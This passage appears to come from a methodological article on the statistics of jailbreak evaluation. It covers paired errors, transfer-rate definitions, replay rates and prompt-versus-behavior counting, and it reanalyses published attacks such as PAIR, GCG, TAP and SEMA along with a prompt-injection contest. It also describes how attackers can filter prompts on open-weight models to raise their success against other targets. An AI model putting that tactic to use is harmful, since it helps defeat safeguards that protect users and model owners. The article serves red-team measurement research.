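√(0.36 × 0.64/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.062, or 6.2 points.

But some requests are easier than others, and a target that answers a request plainly is more likely to answer it under attack. The two rates therefore tend to rise and fall together from one sample of behaviors to the next, and much of that variation drops out of the difference. The paired calculation allows for this by using only the behaviors that changed. With 20 gains, 4 losses and n = 100 behaviors, the standard error is

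√(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)²/n) / n = 0.046, or 4.6 points.

A 95 percent interval for the net gain is about 7 to 25 points with pairing and about 4 to 28 points without it. An evaluator using two separate samples would need about 182 behaviors in each to match the paired precision. Pairing requires no extra queries, but the evaluator has to record both outcomes for each behavior.

The same record can be used for McNemar's test. If the attack had no effect, each of the 24 changed behaviors would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would then happen about once in 650 trials.

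A rescaled gain needs its own standard error. *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data* (Rosenheim and Hoy, 1989) reports that insecticide researchers were correcting the death rate with Abbott's formula but still using the variance of the uncorrected rate, which made their results look more reliable than they were. The same mistake is easy to make with jailbreaks. In the invented table, the standard error is 4.8 points for the 36 percent success rate, but for the rescaled gain of 20 percent it is about 5.5 points with pairing and 7.2 without.

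### When the raw rate is the right one

Subtraction is wrong for some purposes. A company deciding whether to deploy the target model may want to know how much harmful output the target would give to people who use the attack. The raw 36 percent measures this. It includes 16 behaviors that the target would also have answered without the attack, but those answers are just as harmful.

Net gain can rank two targets in the wrong order when the aim is to judge how safe they are. Suppose one target answers none of the plain requests and 30 percent of the attack prompts, while another answers 40 percent and 60 percent. The attack adds more on the first target, 30 points against 20, but the second gives harmful answers twice as often under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to decide whether a rate is evidence about the safety of a system or the efficacy of an attack. The raw rate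 suits claims about the system, and net gain suits claims about the attack.

In Chu and colleagues' table, one of the suffix attacks scored 44 percent on GPT-3.5, the same as the plain requests. The net gain of zero fairly describes the attack's effect, at least on average over that list, but it would be absurd to judge GPT-3.5 by it, because the model answered 44 percent of the requests with or without the suffix.

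Even the raw rate can understate what an attacker gets, because attackers can also ask plainly. In the invented table, the target answered 40 behaviors in at least one of the two runs. It answered 16 in both, 20 only under attack and 4 only when asked plainly. An attacker who tries both ways therefore gets answers for 40 percent of behaviors, compared with 36 percent from the attack alone. Trying both ways takes two attempts per behavior, so the fair baseline for the 40 percent is the share of behaviors that the target answers at least once when asked plainly twice.

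## Counting only attacks that worked on the source model

Net gain compares two runs on the target model and does not use results from the source model. In the full version of the invented table, the attack prompt worked on the source for 60 of the 100 behaviors. The target answered 30 of those 60 prompts and 6 of the 40 that failed on the source. We can use these counts to calculate the raw and source-conditioned rates, a joint rate, and a ratio.

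| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, P(T) | Worked on the target: 36 | All prompts: 100 | 36% |
| Source-conditioned, P(T given S) | Worked on both: 30 | Worked on the source: 60 | 50% |
| Joint, P(S and T) | Worked on both: 30 | All prompts: 100 | 30% |
| Ratio, P(T) / P(S) | Worked on the target: 36 | Worked on the source: 60 | 60% |

### What each rate is for

The raw rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who has to send every prompt untested. If the attacker can first test the prompts on an open-weight source model and send only those that work, the source-conditioned rate is more relevant. Filtering this way raises the success rate per prompt sent from 36 to 50 percent and reduces the failed attempts the target's owner sees from 64 to 30. However, the attacker misses the 6 behaviors on which the prompt failed on the source but would have worked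 on the target.

The joint rate measures how much weakness the two models share. The same prompt gets past both on 30 percent of behaviors, which is the source-conditioned rate times the source's own success rate (0.50 × 0.60). Some of this overlap would occur by chance. If the two models failed independently, at rates of 60 and 36 percent, both would fail on 21.6 percent of behaviors (0.60 × 0.36), so only the remaining 8.4 points suggest a common cause.

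*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyzes a public contest to attack 22 models, interprets high transfer rates as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and warns of correlated failures. But the transfer experiment used only attacks that had worked on the source model. A target that complies with most prompts will comply with most of those too, whichever model they came from. To show that the weakness is shared, evaluators would also have to test the target on prompts that failed on the source. In the invented table, the target answered 15 percent of the prompts that had failed on the source and 50 percent of those that had worked.

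The ratio shows how strong an attack is on the target relative to the source. It isn't a proportion, because the numerator includes the 6 prompts that failed on the source, and it can exceed 100 percent if the attack succeeds more often on the target. Its advantage is that readers can calculate it from the attack's success rate on each model, whereas the same totals, 60 and 36, are consistent with a joint rate anywhere from 0 to 36 percent and a source-conditioned rate anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

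A ratio also suits attacks that write new prompts for each target. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an attacking system learned over 10,000 trials on one model which kinds of instruction tend to work, then made 5,000 attempts on another model without further training. The two models received different prompts, so we can't count how many prompts that worked on the first also worked on the second. The paper instead divides the success rate after the move by a same-model rate, and reports 86 percent "retention" (0.312/0.363) for one version that moved from Llama 3 to Mistral.

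For attacks on image systems, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead divides the transferred attack's success rate by that of the same attack developed directly on the target. This distinguishes poor transfer from a target that resists the attack even when it is developed there. The ratio is undefined if the direct attack never works, and the paper excludes those cases.

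### Conventions in published work

Research on image classifiers already used more than one convention. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the "fooling rate" the most popular metric. If P altered images fool the source and Q of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is Q/P, which is a source-conditioned rate. *TRS* (2021) uses a joint definition, which also requires both models to classify the unaltered image correctly. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to count a behavior only if both models refuse the plain request. In the invented table, at most 16 of the 30 behaviors would qualify, because the target answered the other 14 when asked plainly.

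*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) favors the conditional rate, arguing that a joint rate also depends on how well the attack performs on the source model and so prevents accurate comparison between settings. That is a good reason to use the conditional rate when studying what happens to an attack once it has worked on the source. Someone choosing between two attacks will usually care about source performance too, since an attack that rarely works there produces few successes that could transfer.

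Papers on language models are just as divided. In the raw rate in *JailBound*, TSR(M_b | M_a, Q), the bar marks the model on which the researchers optimized the attacks. It does not mean that the rate counts only attacks that worked on that model. Meade and colleagues also scored their triggers on every target, whether or not the triggers had worked on the source. They kept the trigger with the lowest loss from each search, where loss is how the search measures progress. Two of the three triggers that they found on a pair of Llama 2 models got no harmful responses even from that pair. The failure of such a trigger on another model is poor evidence about transfer, because the trigger did not work on the source models either.

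A paper's wording and formula can also define different rates. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes its rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer from large models to small ones. This is a source-conditioned rate. The formula counts a success only when both models give a harmful response, but divides by all requests, which makes it a joint rate. On the invented table, the rate would be 50 percent using the wording and 30 percent using the formula.

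Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, give the source-conditioned rate a formal definition. They make one attack per request, keep the attacks that work on the source and try only those on the target. Let S_i be 1 if the attack for request i works on the source and 0 if it doesn't, and define T_i in the same way for the target. Their transfer attack success rate is then

TASR@1 = Σ S_i T_i / Σ S_i,

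which estimates P(T | S). The "@1" means one attempt per request. Their reason for choosing this form is the filtering attacker, who screens prompts on a small or open model before using them on a large or closed one.

Feng and colleagues repeat the experiment and average the results. Anyone who does this should total the transfers and the source successes across runs before dividing. If one run has 1 transfer from 1 source success and another has 1 from 9, the two transfer rates average 56%, although only 2 of the 10 attacks (20%) transferred.

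### Reversals in published tables

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) report the percentage of successful source jailbreaks that also work on the target. They compare their own method, PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, with GCG, the automated suffix search by Zou and colleagues. They ran both on Vicuna 13B with the 100 behaviors in JailbreakBench and sent the successful prompts to GPT-3.5. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for illustrating the arithmetic.

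| | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors on which the attack worked on Vicuna, out of 100 | 88 | 56 |
| Share of those that transferred to GPT-3.5 | 52% | 57% |
| Number that transferred (derived) | about 46 | about 32 |

GCG has the higher source-conditioned rate, but PAIR has the higher joint rate, 46 percent compared with 32 percent. The paper doesn't report the counts in the last row, which are the product of the two rows above. Every percentage in its transfer table matches a whole number of prompts out of 48, 56 or 88, the number of source successes in each case. Only about half of the whole percentages from 0 to 100 are possible with 48 or 56 prompts, so the match supports reading the percentages as shares of source successes.

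Chao and colleagues conclude that PAIR's prompts from Vicuna transfer more readily than GCG's on every model except GPT-3.5. That exception depends on the denominator. GCG leads by 5 points among attacks that worked on Vicuna, but the standard error of that gap is about 8.5 points if the two sets of prompts are treated as independent samples. PAIR leads by 14 points on the joint rates, which is about two standard errors. The source-conditioned comparison also compares results on 88 behaviors with results on 56, and the 56 could be easier.

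The raw rates are unknown because the paper doesn't report how GPT-3.5 would have responded to the prompts that failed on Vicuna. PAIR's prompts failed on Vicuna for 12 behaviors and GCG's for 44, so PAIR's raw rate could be anywhere from 46 to 58 percent and GCG's anywhere from 32 to 76 percent. An attacker who can't filter prompts therefore can't tell from these results which method to use.

A later table in the same paper, on defenses, seems to mix two denominators. Before any defense, it lists success rates on GPT-3.5 of 51 percent for PAIR and 57 percent for GCG. PAIR attacks GPT-3.5 directly, and its figure covers all 100 behaviors. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so it can't attack GPT-3.5 directly, and its 57 percent appears to be the transfer rate from 56 prompts. Out of all 100 behaviors, GCG's rate would be 32 percent.

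A larger reversal appears in the results of Feng and colleagues, who tested attacks that spread a request over several messages. The table below compares three of these attacks on 520 requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source and GPT-4.1 mini as the target. The joint rates are calculated by multiplying the first two columns.

| Attack | Worked on the source | Source-conditioned | Joint (derived) | Raw |
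|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 9.2% | 68.1% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 36.7% | 58.6% | 21.5% | 58.7% |
| SEMA | 77.2% | 91.1% | 70.3% | 83.3% |

SEMA, the paper's own method, scores highest on every measure. ActorAttack's source-conditioned rate is almost 10 points higher than Jigsaw Puzzle's, but Jigsaw Puzzle has more than three times ActorAttack's joint rate and more than four times its raw rate.

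The gap between the raw and source-conditioned rates also shows how much an attacker gains by filtering. With ActorAttack, filtering the prompts on Llama raises the success rate per prompt from 13 to 68 percent. With Jigsaw Puzzle, filtering doesn't change the rate, because success on Llama is almost useless for predicting success on GPT-4.1 mini, and it would discard more than half of the prompts that would have worked.

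Llama's role in this experiment differs between methods. Feng and colleagues trained SEMA's attacking model against Llama, but they note that several competing methods first generated their prompts in conversation with GPT-4.1 mini. For those methods, Llama only determines which prompts are counted, and a high rate on GPT-4.1 mini partly reflects success on the model the prompts were made for.

### Small and unequal denominators

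A method that rarely works on the source model can still have a high source-conditioned rate, based on only a few prompts. Feng and colleagues also tested FlipAttack, a hand-written method that disguises the text of a request, on 159 HarmBench requests. It worked on Llama 3.1 8B for 1.9 percent of them, which is 3 requests. The reported transfer rate to GPT-4.1 mini is 33.3 percent, so presumably 1 of those 3 transferred. The 95 percent confidence interval for 1 out of 3 is about 6 to 79 percent.

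The other three forms give very different results here. The raw rate is 44.7 percent, because FlipAttack worked on GPT-4.1 mini for 71 of the 159 requests. The joint rate is 1 in 159, or 0.6 percent, and the ratio of 71 to 3 is about 2,400 percent. Llama rarely used a refusal phrase in response to these prompts, but it also rarely gave a harmful answer, probably because it couldn't follow them. It was therefore a poor filter for an attack that worked well on the target. FlipAttack never worked on Qwen2.5 3B, so the transfer table has a dash for that source because the rate would be 0 divided by 0.

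*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) prints each result as x out of y, so readers can see how small the denominators are. The paper tests PAIR and its own extension of PAIR, called TAP, on 50 requests. Of the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 18 out of 22 from PAIR and 24 out of 42 from TAP also worked on GPT-4. PAIR has the higher rate, at 82 percent against TAP's 57, but the table marks TAP's result as better because it ranks methods by the number of prompts that transferred. Since both methods began with the same 50 requests, this is equivalent to ranking them by joint rate, which is 48 percent for TAP and 36 percent for PAIR.

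Readers can also use the counts to calculate confidence intervals. The 95 percent intervals here are Wilson intervals, which work better in small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula. From GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus, PAIR transferred 7 out of 22 prompts, or 32 percent, with an interval of about 16 to 53 percent. TAP transferred 6 out of 42, or 14 percent, with an interval of about 7 to 28 percent. PAIR's rate is more than twice as high, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance.

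Printed counts can also reveal inconsistencies. GCG's results in this table are out of 50, but its 98 percent success rate on Vicuna would leave only 49 successful prompts.

Transfer rates from two papers can have the same denominator and still not be comparable. For transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, Mehrotra and colleagues report 4 out of 50 (8 percent) for GCG and 8 out of 47 (17 percent) for PAIR. Chao and colleagues report 57 percent for GCG and 52 percent for PAIR on nominally the same pair of models. The two papers used different requests, judges and versions of GPT-3.5.

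Studies of newer models have small denominators too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a contest in which people hid instructions in emails, code and web pages that an AI agent would read. The organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best, succeeding 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. With only 44 attacks, a rate of 44 percent has a confidence interval of about 30 to 58 percent.

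The contest's overall transfer rates use another denominator, the attacks that worked on at least one model, including the target itself. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks, or 2.5 percent, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 2,679 include 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5. At least half of those worked again when the organizers reran them, so at least 22 of the 67 successes, about a third, weren't transfers. Leaving out the 44 would lower the rate to 1.7 percent or less.

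## Separating transfer from easy requests and lucky draws

A source-conditioned rate counts only the attack prompts that worked on the source model. Some worked because the attack is strong, but others worked because the request was easy or the source happened to comply on that try. Easy requests make an attack seem to transfer better than it does, and lucky successes make it seem to transfer worse.

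### Easy requests

In the invented table, the attack prompt worked on the source for 60 of the 100 behaviors. The target answered the plain request for 16 of those 60 (27%), but for only 4 of the other 40 (10%). Different models often comply with the same requests, so an evaluator who selects behaviors by success on the source also selects requests that the target is more likely to answer even without the attack.

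| Behaviors | Target answers the plain request | Target answers the attack prompt | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack worked on the source (60) | 16 (26.7%) | 30 (50%) | 23.3 |
| Attack failed on the source (40) | 4 (10%) | 6 (15%) | 5 |
| All (100) | 20 (20%) | 36 (36%) | 16 |

The right baseline for the 50 percent is therefore 26.7 percent, which gives a net gain of 23.3 points. Subtracting the overall plain-request rate of 20 percent instead gives 30 points, but that figure includes answers the target would have given without the attack.

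The same mistake on the 40 source failures gives 15 − 20 = −5 points, as if the attack lowered compliance there, when it raised it by 5. The two errors cancel when weighted by the number of behaviors, since 30 and −5 average to 16 points, and so do 23.3 and 5. An evaluator who checks the results against the overall net gain therefore won't notice the mistake.

With 16 gains and 2 losses among the 60 behaviors, the 23.3-point difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, so the mistaken figure of 30 is well within the margin of error. A larger sample would shrink that margin but wouldn't correct the mistake. The per-behavior records already needed for pairing are enough to correct it.

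Success on the source may still predict success on the target after allowing for easy requests. Attack prompts that succeed on the source have a success rate on the target 35 percentage points higher than those that fail on the source. Among the 80 behaviors whose plain request the target refused, the rate is 16 out of 44 (36 percent) for source successes and 4 out of 36 (11 percent) for source failures. The gap shrinks to 25 points, with a standard error of about 9, so easy requests explain some of it but probably not all.

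One refusal is only a rough sign that a request is hard, since the target may have refused by chance. The 44 probably include more of these chance refusals than the 36 do. Sending each plain request several times would let the evaluator compare behaviors of similar difficulty. Sending the plain requests to the source also helps, because if the source answers one, the attack prompt's success on the source is no evidence that the attack did anything.

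### Lucky successes

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between samples at an average rate of 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1 and 7.8 percent at a temperature of 0. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6 percent of prompts.

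Suppose an evaluator has 100 attack prompts. Half of them work on the source model 90 percent of the time, and the other half work 10 percent of the time. The evaluator tries each prompt once and keeps those that work, which on average will be 45 of the strong prompts and 5 of the weak ones. If the evaluator then retries these 50 on the same model, the strong prompts will produce 40.5 successes on average and the weak ones 0.5, for a total of 41 out of 50, or 82 percent.

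Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for a good result tends to do worse the next time, because luck contributed to the first result. The 82 percent is the source replay rate, the share of source successes that work again in a new attempt on the source.

A target identical to the source would therefore have a source-conditioned transfer rate of 82 percent, and would also answer 18 percent of the prompts that had failed on the source. If a different target scores 70 percent, the attack has lost 12 points by moving to it. Measuring the loss from 100 percent would give 30 points, which is too high because the source itself would not score 100 if the same prompts were run again. The 70 percent is still the correct success rate for an attacker who tries each prompt once on the source and sends the target those that work.

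In general, if p is a prompt's probability of success on the source, the replay rate after selection on one try is

mean(p²) / mean(p) = mean(p) + variance(p) / mean(p).

In the example, the replay rate is 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82. If every prompt worked half the time, the variance would be zero and the replay rate would be 50 percent, the same as with no selection. Selecting on one try raises the replay rate only to the extent that prompts differ in how often they work.

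The selection rule matters too. Here are three rules applied to the same 100 prompts.

| A prompt counts as a source success if it works on | Prompts selected, on average | Source replay rate |
|---|---|---|
| one try out of one | 50 | 82% |
| both of two tries | 41 | 89% |
| at least one of ten tries | 83 | 58% |

Many attack methods follow something like the last rule, because they keep trying until they succeed. Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 100 times, and their language model judge counted half of the requests as answered at least once. An evaluator who recorded those requests as source successes would be testing transfer where no attack had been used.

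In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. When they sent the successful prompts to the same model again, only about 20 percent of the responses were harmful. People had checked every response that the judge flagged in the original runs, so judge errors probably explain little of the drop. If such prompts worked 15 percent of the time on another model, the transfer rate would look poor, but they would be working three quarters as often as they did when resent to the original model.

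Lucky successes can also come from false alarms by the judge, which become more likely with repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection. Random false alarms mostly disappear on replay, which lowers the replay rate. But if a judge misreads a certain kind of response every time, the false successes will recur on replay, so a high replay rate is not evidence that the judge is right.

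Luck also complicates the finding by Angell and colleagues that transfer depends partly on how strongly a jailbreak works on the source. A prompt that worked on the source once by chance is unlikely to work there again or on any other model. Some of the relationship between strength and transfer would therefore appear even if the target were an exact copy of the source.

### Replaying attacks on the same model

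Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured replay and transfer in the same experiment. Each target had a task, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker supplied text meant to make it break a rule of that task, not requests for harmful material. An automatic check tested whether the target had broken the rule, for instance by looking for a planted password in the output.

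Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target, in 945 contests over 21 tasks. The attacker had up to 15 tries, and the contest ended at the first success. The attacker could see the results of its earlier tries, while the target started afresh each time. Attackers succeeded in 108 contests, only 3 of them on the first try.

The researchers then took 62 successful contests that also passed a conservative check, and kept the attacker's inputs unchanged and in their original order. They replayed each sequence three times on each of the three models, for a total of 558 trials. In each trial they sent the inputs one at a time, each in a fresh session, until one worked or the sequence ran out.

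| Attack found on | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16/36 (44%) | 5/36 (14%) | 3/36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1/36 (3%) | 25/36 (69%) | 26/36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3/114 (3%) | 6/114 (5%) | 84/114 (74%) |

The sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2 percent, 95 percent interval 58.1 to 75.8) on the model where the attacker had found them. They worked in 44 of 372 trials (11.8 percent, 95 percent interval 7.3 to 17.2) on the other two models. The intervals account for the dependence between trials of the same sequence.

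A third of the trials failed even when the attacks were replayed on the original model, so the fair standard for the transfer rate is 67 percent. The transfer rate of 11.8 percent is 55 points below that standard, so luck can't explain most of the shortfall. For single pairs of models, though, the replay rate can change the conclusion. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72 percent of the time and on GPT-5.4 itself only 69 percent of the time, so there is no sign that they became less effective when transferred. Comparing the 72 percent with 100 percent instead would suggest a loss of more than a quarter.

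Attacks found on Opus 4.6 succeeded least often when replayed on their source model, at 44 percent. Their 14 percent success rate on GPT-5.4 is nearly a third of that. These comparisons are rough because only 12 sequences came from Opus, and the interval for its replay rate runs from 25 to 67 percent.

The 67 percent probably overstates the replay rate for the winning inputs alone, because each trial also resubmitted the earlier inputs that had failed in the contest, giving them another chance to work. But if any of the three hosted models changed between the contests and the replays, some attacks may have stopped working because of the change rather than luck.

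Easy tasks may account for some of the transfer. When the task was to draft support replies, attackers beat each of the three models in at least 8 of 15 contests. Gemini was also the weakest target in the original contests, where attackers beat it 16.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 7.9 percent for Opus. Of the 44 successes on another model, 26 came from attacks that moved from GPT-5.4 to Gemini, and the transfer rate for the other five pairs together was 5.4 percent. Jain and colleagues replayed only sequences that had succeeded, so it isn't clear how often attacks that failed on GPT-5.4 would have worked on Gemini.

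### Models that share part of their training

A replay tests a jailbreak again on its source model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested targets that differ slightly from the source. They started with 25 collections of pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. For each collection, they used three models from separate pretraining runs and gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Any two of them may share a pretraining run, only the pretraining data, or neither.

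The researchers sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each. They called a prompt reliable on a model if it avoided a refusal at least 90 percent of the time, leaving out incoherent responses. Then they calculated how often a prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another.

| What the two models share | Second model, if reliable on the first | 95% interval | Second model, if not reliable on the first (derived) |
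|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 75.0% | 74.0–75.9% | 7% |
| Pretraining data only | 60.9% | 59.4–62.2% | 11% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 57.1–60.2% | 11% |

The paper doesn't report the last column, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures. About 21.6 percent of prompts are reliable on a typical model. For two models from the same run, 10.8 percent of prompts are reliable on exactly one of them, or 5.4 percent for each model. Of the 78.4 percent of prompts that are not reliable on the first model, about 7 percent (5.4 divided by 78.4) are therefore reliable on the second.

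A prompt that is reliable on one model is far more likely than other prompts to be reliable on another model, even one trained on different data. A new pretraining run accounts for 14 points of the drop, and changing the data as well adds only 2 more.

These rates aren't adjusted for luck, which lowers even the 75.0 percent. A prompt with a true success rate of 90 percent has only a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least 18 times out of 20, so two tests of the same model would also sometimes give different results. Most disagreements between models from the same run seem to come from prompts that narrowly miss this threshold on one model. In 240,825 comparisons, only one prompt succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on one model and at most 10 percent on its counterpart.

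Chang and colleagues did remove the effect of lucky draws from another measure. They used half of the first model's responses to pick the 10% of prompts that worked best on it, and the other half to estimate those prompts' success rate. Then they divided the second model's average success rate on the same prompts by the first model's. The ratio was 0.994 for models from the same run, 0.931 for models that share only data, and 0.919 for models that share neither.

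By this measure the best prompts lose less than 1 percent of their strength between models from the same run, and about 8 percent between models trained on different data. These losses are much smaller than they appear in the table, partly because the ratio removes luck and partly because it uses average success rates. A prompt that falls from 92 to 88 percent counts as a small loss in the ratio but as a complete failure in the table.

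Choosing the best attack also selects for luck. The prompts included 91 jailbreak templates, fixed wordings that can carry different requests. The same template was best on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 percent of pairs that shared just the data. Models from the same run can disagree only because of the second round of safety training and sampling noise.

The templates also let the researchers separate general effects from those of a particular prompt. They used 1,212 prompts combining the 91 templates with 300 requests. For each model, they estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty, and subtracted both. They then correlated what remained between models, correcting for sampling noise.

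| What the two models share | Correlation before subtraction | Correlation after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The gap between the first two rows grows from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between separately trained models therefore comes from templates that are strong on all of them and requests that are easy for all of them. Only the easy requests are a problem for a transfer rate, because a template that works on every model is what an attacker wants. An evaluator should correct for request difficulty but not for template strength.

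The judge in this study was lenient. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8 percent, but correction with human labels lowered this to 27.8 percent (interval 23.0 to 32.4). The correction doesn't cover the carry-over rates, so some prompts may look "reliable" because the judge repeatedly misclassifies refusals of them as non-refusals. Models from the same run write very similar responses, so the judge may make the same errors on each, which could inflate their 75.0 percent carry-over rate.

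To test for this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models from the same run still agreed more than models that shared only data. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with the judge's. The direction of the difference therefore seems sound, but its size is uncertain.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the much larger models people use. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but they did not test larger models because training several from scratch would have cost too much. All 150 models also had the same safety training. When the researchers changed the safety examples for some models, two models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs with the same safety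 training. Models from different companies usually share neither a pretraining run nor safety training, so reliable prompts probably carry over between them less often than in this study, where 58.7 percent did.

### Applying both corrections

Easy requests and lucky successes distort a transfer rate in opposite directions, so correcting for only one can make the rate more misleading. For example, suppose the evaluator in the running example sends every attack prompt and every plain request to the source once more after the selection, and the target's results are the same as before.

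| Behaviors | Model | Attack prompt answered | Plain request answered | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 source successes | Source, fresh try | 48 (80%) | 9 (15%) | 65 |
| 60 source successes | Target | 30 (50%) | 16 (26.7%) | 23.3 |
| 40 source failures | Source, fresh try | 12 (30%) | 2 (5%) | 25 |
| 40 source failures | Target | 6 (15%) | 4 (10%) | 5 |

On the 60 selected behaviors, the attack raises compliance by 65 percentage points on the source and 23.3 on the target, so about 36 percent of its effect carries over. The uncorrected transfer rate is 50 percent. Dividing that by the replay rate of 80 percent corrects for lucky draws but not for easy requests, and the result of 62.5 percent is even further from 36. The 36 percent figure has the source gain as its denominator, so it becomes unstable if the attack adds little on the source. The evaluator should therefore report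 both net gains as well.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a selection rule, such as success on one try, and use it to sort the attack prompts into source successes and source failures.
2. Send the prompts from both groups to the source again and to the target, with the same judge and the same number of tries.
3. Send the plain requests for both groups to both models.
4. Report the transfer rate together with the source replay rate, the target's rate for source failures, and the plain-request rates for the same behaviors.

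The score should not include the responses used for selection. In the example with 50 strong and 50 weak prompts, averaging the selecting try with one fresh try would give a replay rate of 91 percent instead of 82. An evaluator who already has many responses per prompt can avoid new queries by using half of them to select and the other half to score, as Chang and colleagues did. If queries are expensive, a random sample of the source failures is enough to estimate their rate.

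Comparing the transfer rate with the target's compliance rate on prompts that failed on the source shows whether success on the source predicts success on the target. A transfer rate of 50 percent means little if the target also answers 45 percent of the prompts that failed on the source. The replay rate, measured by rerunning the successful prompts on the source, shows how much of the transfer rate's shortfall from 100 percent would have occurred without changing models. When a paper doesn't report the replay rate, the shortfall is only an upper limit on what the attack lost by moving to the target.

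## Counting by prompt or by behavior

The invented table has one attack prompt per behavior, but many attack methods produce dozens, and some behaviors have far more working prompts than others. The evaluator then has to choose whether to count prompts or behaviors, and the choice can triple the transfer rate.

### Three totals

Suppose an evaluator tries many attack prompts per behavior on a source model, keeps the ones that work, and sends those to a target model. Five behaviors have at least one prompt that worked on the source.

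| Behavior | Prompts that worked on the source | Of those, worked on the target | Behavior's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 50 | 33 | |

The per-prompt rate is the share of all prompts that succeed, 33/50 or 66 percent. The behavior-average rate is the mean of the five behaviors' own rates, (80 + 20 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 or 20 percent. The at-least-one rate is the share of behaviors for which at least one prompt succeeds, 2/5 or 40 percent. If behavior i has m_i prompts, of which t_i transfer, and there are N behaviors, the three are

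- per-prompt: Σ t_i / Σ m_i
- behavior-average: (1/N) Σ (t_i / m_i)
- at-least-one: (number of behaviors with t_i ≥ 1) / N.

All three rates are source-conditioned, and a paper could call any of them its transfer rate. Their names also vary. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, calls the per-prompt rate "attempt-pooled" and the behavior-average rate "case-weighted".

The per-prompt rate is also an average of the behaviors' rates, weighted by the number of prompts for each behavior. Behavior A has 40 of the 50 prompts, so its 80 percent rate gets four-fifths of the weight. The per-prompt rate equals the unweighted average if every behavior has the same number of prompts, or if the number of prompts is uncorrelated with the behavior's rate. Otherwise, the gap is the covariance between a behavior's prompt count m_i and its rate, divided by the mean of m_i. Here that is 4.6/10,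 or 46 percentage points.

Medical statisticians have the same problem in trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example with three small hospitals of 10 patients each, where the treatment effect is 5, and three large ones of 100 patients each, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 per patient and 3 per hospital. Both averages are correct, and Kahan, Li and colleagues advise choosing between them based on the research question. The effect on the average patient matters most for a program meant to reduce deaths, but the effect on the average doctor may matter too if the program is meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics.

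### How filtering changes the weights

In a transfer experiment, the evaluator can create the imbalance between behaviors by filtering prompts, whereas hospitals in a trial differ in size before anyone is treated. Suppose the 50 prompts were filtered from an original set of 500, which had 50 for each of ten behaviors. Filtering raised behavior A's share from 10 percent to 80 percent and left five behaviors with no prompts.

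Filtering by prompt therefore weights each behavior by how often its prompts worked on the source. Behaviors that are easy to elicit from the source are often easy to elicit from the target, so this weighting usually raises the per-prompt rate. Picking one surviving prompt at random from each behavior would remove the extra weight and give an expected rate equal to the behavior average of 20 percent. Feng and colleagues don't face this choice because they make only one attack per request.

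Even with equal weighting, the five behaviors with no source success drop out of all three totals because their own rates are 0/0. This can penalize a stronger attack. Suppose a second attack finds the same 50 prompts, plus one working prompt for each of the five missing behaviors, and none of the new prompts transfers. The per-prompt rate falls from 66 to 60 percent, the behavior average from 20 to 10, and the at-least-one rate from 40 to 20, although the second attack does everything the first one did. If the evaluator divides by the full list of ten behaviors, the at-least-one rate becomes the joint rate counted by behavior, which is 20 percent for both attacks.

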